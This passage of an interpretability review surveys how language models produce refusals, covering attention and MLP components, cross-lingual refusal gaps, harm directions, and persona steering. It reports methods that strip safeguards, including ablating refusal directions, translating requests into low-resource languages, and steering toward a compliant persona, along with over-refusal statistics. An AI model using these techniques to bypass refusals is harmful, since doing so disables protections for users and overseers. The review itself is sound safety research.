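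However, accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by about two percentage points on average, and five of the six models refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Mistral's rate of over-refusal rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, which is hard to reconcile with Chu and colleagues' description of the changes in over-refusal as marginal. In Llama 2, over-refusal fell slightly, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of its safety gain could therefore come from less coherent replies, because an automatic classifier counted any reply without harmful content as safe.

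The improvement suggests that these components contribute to refusal, but it doesn't show that the three stages are the only route. The components' effects also don't simply add up. In Llama 3, scaling both kinds of heads raised the share of safe replies to a stronger attack from 14% to 89%, but scaling the safety neurons as well reduced it to 27%.

### Attention or MLPs?

Frank and Chu and colleagues start from attention heads. In two other studies the MLP blocks appear more important.

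Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion weights. They trained probes on the vector that each block adds to the residual stream. In all 36 models, harm was easier to read from the attention updates than from the MLP updates, especially in early layers. Their measure of refusal writing is the increase in support for refusal words across each block, compared between harmful and harmless prompts:

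harm-selective writing = average increase on harmful prompts − average increase on harmless prompts

Subtracting the harmless average removes any general tendency to promote refusal words. By this measure, the MLP blocks together contributed more than the attention blocks in every chat model, and most of their contribution came from late layers.

The base models already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, and post-training did not systematically improve this. However, post-training increased the MLP blocks' harm-selective writing in all 18 base–chat pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the MLP blocks' positive contributions in the typical base model and 64% in the typical chat model. The increase was specific to refusal. Before post-training, the MLP blocks promoted refusal words about as strongly as comparable sets of other words (a ratio of 1.10). Afterwards, they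 promoted refusal words about four times as strongly as the other words (4.20).

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two stages are connected. Changing the attention updates in early layers shifted the support for refusal at the end of the network. Resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of this shift, while resetting later attention updates had a smaller effect. This suggests that much of the influence of early attention on refusal passes through later MLP blocks. Separating the stages also helps to describe how jailbreaks differ. Some weaken both harm recognition and refusal writing, while others leave recognition fairly strong and mainly weaken the writing.

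In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights could make a model refuse. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights per model, and each pair matched a safety-trained model with one that had no safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model, gave it harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had originally refused, and read the replies by hand. In the larger of their tests, copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse eight.

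This comparison somewhat favours the MLP blocks, because they hold several times as many weights as the attention blocks in these models. The figures also imply that at least 31 of the 100 refusals needed more than either set of weights alone. The MLP weights also restored 33 of 100 mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, compared with two for the attention weights, so copying whole MLP blocks doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

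Zong and colleagues then looked for the most important layers by copying the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. A search that added the most useful block at each step chose layers 8–11 first for both pairs of models and on all three sets of harmful prompts, but this choice rested on small differences. In the larger test, these layers alone restored only 13 of 100 refusals, against 11 for the next best block, and in the Llama pair no single block ever restored more than two of 30. The effects of the blocks also weren't additive, since six of the seven blocks together restored 64 refusals in the larger test, slightly more than all seven did.

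### Why the studies disagree

The methods answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Intervention or measurement | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Swapping the activation of one head between matched prompts | Likelihood of a continuation | An attention head acts as a weak early trigger |
| Chu and colleagues | Swapping the output of a set of detection heads | Contribution of later refusal heads | Refusal heads depend on detection heads in five of six models |
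| Weng and colleagues | Comparing the residual stream before and after each block | Support for refusal words | Late MLP blocks add most of the support |
| Zong and colleagues | Copying weights from a safety-trained model | Refusals in generated replies | MLP weights restore far more refusals than attention weights |

Suppose a request is harmful, and an attention head carries that information to the last token of the prompt, where an MLP block turns it into support for refusal words. Attribution identifies the MLP block, because it adds the support directly. Interchange also identifies the attention head, because the MLP block can't produce the right output if the head carries the wrong information. A weight transplant instead measures what safety training changed. If attention already carried the information before safety training, copying the trained attention weights adds little, even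 though the model couldn't refuse without attention. Copying the MLP weights supplies the missing step. All three results could therefore come from the same route, and Weng and colleagues' finding that base models already represent harm makes this explanation plausible.

Some of the disagreement remains. Frank also applied interchange to the MLP layers of Qwen3-8B and found effects of 5.2–8.7 on an internal signal, compared with about 2 for the gate on the same scale. Attention heads may seem to control refusal partly because researchers have tested them more often than MLP layers.

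The studies also differ on depth. Weng and colleagues point to the last quarter of the network, while Zong and colleagues point to layers 8–11. Middle layers may prepare a signal that later layers turn into words. A measure based on refusal words would then mostly detect the later layers' contribution. The models may also differ. When Zong and colleagues copied attention and MLP weights together in the Qwen-based pair, the second half of the layers restored more refusals than the first (44 of 100, against 24). In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on one benchmark and the second half restored none. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows where refusal-related information is stored, not how the model computes with it.

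### What refusal draws on

Knowing which components write a refusal does not tell us what information they use. Reblitz-Richardson swapped moral representations between matched requests in OLMo-3. These representations came from contrasting moral and neutral texts. Each swap covered 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions, and the table shows how much of a full swap's effect each one reproduced.

| Directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
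|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping only a direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, and adding more moral content did not increase that share. The harm direction therefore leaves about two-thirds of the effect unexplained.

With only 42 pairs of requests, the confidence interval for the main difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. The argument relies instead on the flat refusal curve, which appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so the swaps measure changes in an internal refusal signal rather than in actual refusals.

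In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal seems to draw on broader moral content. At a comparable depth, swapping the moral representations reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but barely affected OLMo-3's. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson reports only the similarity between directions, which suggests that refusal depends on harm but doesn't test it.

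This is the second study in which a Llama 3 model is the exception. In the first, Chu and colleagues found a weak link between detection heads and refusal heads, and they suggest that the pathway in Llama 3 is more diffuse or partly bypasses the detection heads. Reblitz-Richardson's results also point to a difference in timing. Llama's refusal signal seems to settle before layer 16, because removing harmful content lowers the signal consistently in earlier layers but not at layer 16. An experiment at a single layer may therefore miss a route that affected the refusal signal in earlier layers.

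### How localised is refusal, and does this change with size?

Refusal is partly localised by stage. Harm recognition is readable early, mainly from attention, and much of the refusal signal is written later, mainly by MLP blocks. But each stage involves many components. In OLMo-3, the attention head that contributed most to the refusal signal supplied 11.7% of the specific contribution from heads. The top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP blocks supplied 38% of everything written at the token where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision.

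All these components write into a low-dimensional space. In the four models that Reblitz-Richardson studied, activations at the decision token varied mainly along 8 to 15 independent directions, although the vectors have thousands of entries. This helps explain how ablating one direction can stop refusals when disabling one head has almost no effect.

Frank's comparison of smaller and larger models from the same family is the best evidence on model size. Frank first altered the output of single attention heads and recorded the strongest effect, then used activation interchange to measure the share of the gap that the selected head closed.

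| Family | Weights (billions) | Strongest effect of altering one head | Gap closed by interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 | 8 times weaker | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 32 | 1.3 times weaker | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 → 14 | 17 times weaker | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 → 72 | about 57 times weaker | 2.4% → 1.3% |

In the first test, single heads matter less in the larger models of every family. The second test shows the same pattern in three of the four families, with Qwen3 as the exception. Some decline is expected because larger models have more heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 784, while Qwen2.5-72B has 5,120. But the drop for Qwen2.5 in the first test is much steeper than the increase in heads, which suggests that the computation also becomes more evenly distributed.

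It's less clear that larger models have a gate. In every pair of models, Frank's screening method selected heads closer to the end of the network in the larger one. In Qwen2.5-72B the selected head is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads, and the one with the larger effect when removed did not start the process when copied into a harmless prompt. A large model might have a group of heads that acts as a gate, but these screens would not reveal it because they tested heads one at a time.

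The trend makes single-head tests less useful for checking how a large model refuses, though Frank did not test models above 72 billion weights. Larger models do not necessarily refuse more robustly. Arditi and colleagues' ablation of one direction still worked in models with up to 72 billion weights, a size at which no single head appears to matter much.

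## Why does a model refuse in one language and comply in another?

Translating a request changes its words but keeps its meaning, so translation directly tests whether refusal depends on meaning. Wang and colleagues obtained their English and Yoruba compliance rates this way, using PolyRefuse, their set of English requests with machine translations into 13 other languages. The table shows the full results for three open chat models.

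| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
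| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba differs sharply from the other languages in all three models. It is also the only clearly low-resource language in the set, meaning developers have little text in it to train on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with more than 1% of the archive to 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in languages with less than 0.1%. The models still answered about 90% of harmless requests in this last group.

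The amount of text doesn't explain everything. Japanese belongs to the top group, yet Llama complied with a quarter of the Japanese requests. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 24.7% of requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. Speakers of Tajik and Persian can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian. The two studies used different models and judges, but a gap this wide suggests that the script matters too.

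### Failing to refuse and failing to understand

All of these figures count replies that aren't refusals, and a model that misunderstands a request is unlikely to refuse it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had two native speakers per language score six models' replies to 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, rating comprehension and harm separately. Models that refused up to 69% of the English requests refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, which the researchers attribute to poor comprehension. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

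Some of the gap is real, however. Harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English.

The Yoruba figures in PolyRefuse therefore mix two failures in unknown proportions. Judging the replies in machine translation makes the failures harder to separate, because the translation can turn a garbled reply into a fluent one. The Yoruba requests may also have lost more meaning in translation than those in other languages. When Wang and colleagues translated the requests back into English, the Yoruba versions scored 72 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, while the ten other languages they checked scored between 82 and 91.

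### One direction for many languages

Despite these large gaps, languages seem to share a refusal mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ablated a refusal direction computed from English requests, compliance rose in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

Steering was less effective in languages where the model rarely refused to begin with. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba. Ivanova found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, where the English direction reduced compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

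Transfer also depends on the source language. The Belarusian direction controlled refusal in English almost as well as the English direction did, whereas the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on it. At the layer Ivanova used, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, although the two were more alike in later layers. The Bashkir direction's failure may be due to the method as much as to the model, because a difference in means captures refusal only if the model refuses many of the harmful prompts used to compute it, and the model refuses few in Bashkir.

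If the direction is shared, something else must keep the model from refusing. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together in many languages for the refusal signal to be decisive. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each prompt compares the average distance a to its own group with the average distance b to the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

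A score near 1 means the two groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest score in every model. The other languages fit the explanation less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model refused far more reliably in German. Wang and colleagues point out that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score.

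A deeper problem with the silhouette score is that it uses every dimension of the activations, while refusal depends on very few. Harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts could be far apart overall while both fall short of the point on the refusal direction where the model starts to refuse. In the larger Qwen model that Ivanova tested, though, the scores followed refusal more closely, at 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and below 0.09 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

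Within a single language, refusal also depends on where a request's activations lie along a direction. Wang and colleagues took harmful requests that a model had answered and shifted their activations by the average difference between answered and refused requests. Compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% in the six languages they tested, which did not include Yoruba.

### Where Sarvam-30B writes a refusal

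In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed the signal through the layers of Sarvam-30B to see where it weakens. Sarvam-30B is an open mixture-of-experts model that covers English and the major Indian languages and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers used harmful requests and matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

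The middle layers of this model carry less information about language than the layers before and after them. A probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Guessing would give 17%. Harm becomes detectable in the same middle layers. At layer 11, the harm directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English harm direction.

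From this, Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model's uneven refusals are not a failure to detect harm. Their own measurements complicate that conclusion, because the average signal along the shared harm direction is at least a third weaker outside English. Before scaling, the direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22–25 in the Indian languages. Probes also detected harm about seven percentage points more accurately in English.

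The refusal forms later. Kompella and Mahajan compared the residual stream when the model refused with the residual stream when it complied. The size of the difference grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, and the difference was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer (average cosine at most 0.10). Some later step must therefore turn recognition of harm into a refusal, as in the English-language studies that separate the two.

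That step may differ between languages. For each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. They then compared the lists for two languages with the Jaccard index:

J = number of experts on both lists / number of experts on either list

The average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11, where five to seven of the ten experts were the same. At layer 18 it was 0.03, slightly below the 0.04 expected for random lists. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the shared harm signal ends up in different experts for each language, so refusal could fail in just one language.

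It's also possible that no expert in the last layer tracks harm closely. Each list would then be mostly noise, and the lists would differ even if the model used the same mechanism for every language. Deciding between these explanations would require changing which experts process a request, which the study didn't do.

#### The writer, the opposer and the steering test

Kompella and Mahajan also estimated how much each block contributes to refusal words by multiplying the block's activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. Two blocks in the last layer dominated. The expert block, which they call the writer, pushed towards refusal with an estimated effect of +9.5, while the attention block, which they call the opposer, pushed against it with −8.9. Since these effects nearly cancel, even a moderate change to either block could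 change whether the model refuses, if the linear estimate can be trusted.

They then tested whether a stronger harm signal would bring back the missing refusals. When they added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network, its effect on refusal words faded within about two layers and was gone by the last layer. When they added it again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages (95% confidence interval 50–78%). It also refused 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size made the model refuse only about 13% of those harmful requests.

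The steering test gives the study's most informative result because it strengthened the harm signal without changing the late components. In about two-thirds of the cases, those components then produced a refusal in Hindi or Tamil, which suggests that the signal reaching them had been too weak.

The table compares this steering with the other repairs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A value of 1.09 times the original indicates slight damage, and 23.7 times means the model can barely write.

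| Repair | Complied cases that became refusals | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the harm direction for every generated token | 65% | Not measured |
| Halving the opposer's output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reducing the opposer's output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Doubling the writer's output | 50%, from six cases with degraded text | 2.16 |
| Tripling the expert that processes every token | 0% | 23.7 |
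| Editing or removing single attention heads | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

Halving the opposer's output is clearly the best of the repairs with known side effects, and with it the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Weakening the opposer further did more damage and restored fewer refusals, presumably because the model also needs this attention block for ordinary text. Kompella and Mahajan think that amplifying the writer fails because it pushes the late activations outside their normal range.

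The repair may damage the model more than the perplexity test shows. The test used English Wikipedia text, so it could miss a decline in the model's Tamil or Punjabi, the languages that need the repair. The recovery rates come from different sets of requests, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, shows part of this pattern. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. It also has a late writer and an opposer of equal estimated strength, and its harm-related experts overlap between languages mainly in the middle layers. Amplifying the writer raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and stronger amplification broke the model. Kompella and Mahajan ran this model without reasoning, so only the Sarvam-30B results support the claim that refusal builds up as the model generates text.

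### Weak recognition and failed recognition

A harm signal can be too weak to trigger refusal, or it can be missing. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) looked for both failures in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by the amount of training text available. Tier 1 includes English and Spanish, Tier 3 includes Turkish and Swahili, and Tier 4 includes Yoruba and Zulu. The benchmark contains 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure and length. It includes full translations and three kinds of altered text, which vary the script, the mix of languages or the traces of machine translation.

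The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. With full translations, Llama's average compliance rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to more than 70% in Tiers 3 and 4.

Ifebi and colleagues assume, as in the toy model, that a model refuses when the projection onto the refusal direction exceeds a threshold. They compute that direction from English. They use the term subthreshold activation for cases where the model represents the harm but the projection stays below the threshold. In semantic recovery failure, the projection is small because the representation of harm itself collapses.

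They used probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In the first three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell towards chance in the late layers. Weak recognition would therefore explain many failures in Tier 3, while in parts of Tier 4 recognition seems to fail.

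Ifebi and colleagues also classified each combination of language and layer by the strength of its harm and refusal signals. Most were mixed, meaning both signals were weak. A few in Tier 4 showed a failure of recognition alone, and none showed a strong harm signal with a suppressed refusal signal. This is evidence against a pure writing failure, although the classification depends on the researchers' cut-offs.

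Two of their other results fit this explanation less well. If refusal fails because too little harm signal reaches it, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated across languages in Qwen (r = 0.53), but negatively correlated in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79).

The other puzzle is that the measured angles differ so widely. The angle between the harm-related subspaces of English and another language was 40–65° even in Tier 1, and close to 90° in Tier 4. In Sarvam-30B, the cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of only 26°. Differences in method may account for much of this. Ifebi and colleagues built their subspaces from probe weights, and with fewer than 800 prompts in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, many different sets of weights can separate the same prompts. The increase from Tier 1 to Tier 4 is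 therefore more informative than the size of the angles.

They found that compliance varied less between tiers for code-switched requests, which mix languages within one request, than for full translations. From this they infer that mixing disrupts an internal process that identifies the language and routes the request accordingly. They did not look for such a process, and they leave a direct test to future work. Their probe results and angles come from fully translated requests. Mixed text might instead weaken harm recognition, as translation does.

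### The dispute over recognition and writing

Aziz and colleagues argue that models comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages mainly because a harm signal is present but fails to trigger refusal. They computed one harm direction from ten high-resource languages and projected prompts in all 23 languages onto it. The projections separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages.

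Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2. In English, harmful requests score 3 and harmless ones score 0. In a second language, they score 1 and −2. The two groups are equally far apart in both languages, but the model refuses nothing in the second. Adding 2 to every score in the second language would restore all the refusals without causing over-refusal. In a third language, both groups score 1, so no shift can help because the scores don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

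Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that Aziz and colleagues' test was too easy. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe can separate the two groups by topic or wording. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the probes' AUC on Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages.

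| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The Amharic probe's accuracy was close to chance on lookalike prompts, which suggests that its success on ordinary prompts had little to do with detecting harm. Results for Aya Expanse 8B were similar.

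Translation quality does not seem to explain why the AUC falls more in some languages than in others. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two. Another possible explanation is how models split text into tokens. Qwen2.5 needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Once the analysis accounted for token counts, the resource tier no longer significantly predicted the drop, but nine languages are too few to separate the two factors.

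The overlap check could miss a translation problem with lookalikes. In English, one can "kill" a computer process, but a literal Amharic translation may lose the harmless meaning, which could then reappear when a machine translates the sentence back. Balani and Panda also took their prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal, and describe the 200 prompts in their harmful group as safe requests. In XSTest, however, the 200 contrast prompts are the unsafe ones. This may be only a slip in the text, but the result depends on those labels.

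The studies on both sides, by Aziz and colleagues and by Balani and Panda, read the activations at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal dominates. A probe there may partly measure how close the model is to refusing, instead of whether it recognises harm.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided some of the translation problems. Native speakers corrected machine translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English refusal direction r_en reappears in the average difference r_L between harmful and harmless prompts in another language:

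retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The share was below 10% in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Oppong and colleagues think that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't route them to refusal. One reason they give is that the literal and localised prompts produced nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 or more. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, so some of that similarity comes from the method.

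A low retained share is also consistent with both sides of the dispute, because the harm signal could be weak or could lie along a different direction. The best evidence for the routing account is a single reply in which Mistral, an open model, complied in fluent Swahili with a harmful request it had evidently understood.

### What would settle it

The disagreement is partly about terminology. When a harm signal is present but weak, Aziz and colleagues call the result an action failure, while Balani and Panda call it a degraded representation. How to repair the failure depends on whether the model refuses once the signal is strong enough, and Aziz and colleagues tested something close to this.

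Researchers trained a classifier on activations from high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. If the classifier flagged a request as harmful, they added the harm direction to the model's activations; otherwise, they removed it. Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

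When the models still answered a harmful request, either the classifier had missed the harm, or it had flagged the harm and the model answered despite the added signal. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after | Remaining failures that the classifier had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23% → 57% | 9% → 10% | 71% |
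| Amharic | 4% → 32% | 5% → 10% | 77% |
| Burmese | 30% → 51% | 8% → 11% | 11% |
| Khmer | 31% → 74% | 7% → 16% | 37% |
| Sinhala | 41% → 75% | 12% → 26% | 67% |
| Yoruba | 44% → 87% | 40% → 49% | 62% |

In Burmese, most of the remaining failures come from requests that the classifier missed, which suggests a problem with recognizing harm. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 38% of the flagged ones. Together with the near-chance result for lookalikes, this suggests that Qwen has trouble in Amharic both recognizing harmful requests and refusing the ones it recognizes. In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate before the intervention, so its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

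The reason also varies between models. The classifier had flagged the request in only 6% of Gemma's remaining failures, compared with 50% of Llama's and 68% of Qwen's.

These comparisons have several limitations. The fixed amount of added signal may be too small for some languages, and a broken reply can count as a failure to refuse. Broken replies are a particular concern in Amharic, where native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found severely corrupted text from Qwen2.5. Human raters agreed with the automatic judge on 92.5% of the 600 replies they checked. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had labeled a reply a refusal and the raters had not, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may represent these languages better.

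Balani and Panda propose adding the English harm direction to prompts in low-resource languages and checking whether this makes harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless lookalikes. Adding the same vector to every prompt leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged at that layer, so any improvement would have to come from later layers.

Activation interchange would be a more direct test, and Ifebi et al. and Oppong et al. both recommend causal experiments of this kind. A researcher would run a harmful request in English and in Amharic. Before refusal writing begins, they would replace the Amharic activation's component along the harm direction with the English one, then let the later layers run as usual. If the model then refuses, its refusal-writing stage works in Amharic and the fault lies in recognition. If it still answers, strengthening recognition along that direction is not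 enough.

Running the same swap on harmless lookalikes, with the matching English lookalike as the source, would show whether the repaired model still answers them. Testing a probe on the original Amharic prompts and lookalikes would show whether the missing signal was weak or absent. Native speakers would need to write the prompts and read the replies. Results from Aziz and colleagues suggest that, in Qwen2.5-7B, the swap would restore most refusals in Burmese but far fewer in Amharic.

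## Why does a persona change whether a model refuses?

Refusal can also fail even when the language and exact wording of a request stay the same. Researchers use the word "persona" for two things that can cause this. An adopted persona is the character a model plays, for instance because a prompt assigns it a role. A user persona is the model's internal representation of the user, including whether they seem curious, selfish or hostile.

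A persona could affect refusal in two ways. It could change how the model interprets the request, so that the same words seem less harmful when they come from a trustworthy user. Or it could block the refusal even though the model still detects the harm. As with languages, the harm signal should weaken if the interpretation changes and stay strong if only the refusal is blocked.

### Who the model takes the user to be

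In an early study of user personas, *Who's Asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, an older chat model from Meta, 100 indirectly worded requests, most of them harmful. The model answered 39% of them, counting any reply that began to answer or showed willingness to. The researchers then changed the user persona, either by putting a statement about the user before the request or by steering the model with a vector computed from about 100 such statements.

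The written statements mostly made the model refuse more often. Most antisocial descriptions lowered the response rate, and among the prosocial ones only curiosity raised it significantly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats users who praise their own character as less credible. The statements also led it to refuse harmless requests. Steering changed the response rate more in both directions and had little effect on responses to harmless requests. The strongest persona vector raised the response rate from 39% to 52%.

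That is a relative increase of about a third, whereas steering directly against refusal raised the rate by only 7.7%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the user persona works better than controlling refusal directly, but their refusal vector may have been poor. They built it from yes/no questions about refusing, and in the early layers it closely resembled the vector for complying, which should be its opposite. Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and it had much stronger effects.

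To see what steering changed, researchers copied activations from the steered request into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they had steered with a prosocial user persona, the model explained the motives more charitably. For example, it described a request for misinformation about a current event as a "fictional study" meant to make readers think critically. It also became more likely to call the user's motives good rather than bad.

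This is direct evidence that the model interpreted the request differently, but the copied activations still contained the steering vector. A vector that represents an unselfish user could produce a description of good motives even if the model represented the request itself exactly as before.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, isolated the user persona in a different way. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 50,000 training conversations, covering 13 attributes such as education and intent. They then trained two matrices:

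u = A h (read), h′ = h + B u (write)

Matrix A compresses the activation vector h into a vector u of 128 numbers, and matrix B writes u into a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts both matrices until the copy gives the same answers about the user as the original, so u must contain the information those answers depend on.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the position of u between adversarial and benign intent predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse. Shifting u towards benign intent lowered refusal of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Random shifts of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the user's inferred gender.

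The result shows that refusal depends on something the model infers about the user's intent, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of that inference from the effect of the request itself. A model usually has to infer intent from what the user asks for, and about half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, so the direction for adversarial intent may also include harm recognition. That direction was also nearly parallel to the directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and low tolerance of errors, which suggests that it represents a broad contrast between difficult and easy users.

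Holmov and colleagues also found that a model represents stated and inferred user attributes differently. Probes trained on explicit statements about Llama's user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations. This may help explain why written descriptions and steering had such different effects on Llama 2.

In a recent deployed model, the user's identity affected the kind of help more than the rate of refusal. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests from 280 user identities. On average, famous AI researchers received outright refusals about as often as ordinary users did, but individual differences were larger. The model gave one researcher substantive help 8 percentage points more often than it gave ordinary users. With another, it gave such help 13 points less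 often and showed suspicion 14 points more often. A compliance rate based only on refusals would not capture most of this variation.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li steered two models towards what they call a compliant persona by adding a vector v at layer 20. They then tried to undo the effect, either by removing the component along v at one layer or by adding the refusal direction. The table gives refusal rates on 313 harmful requests.

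| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
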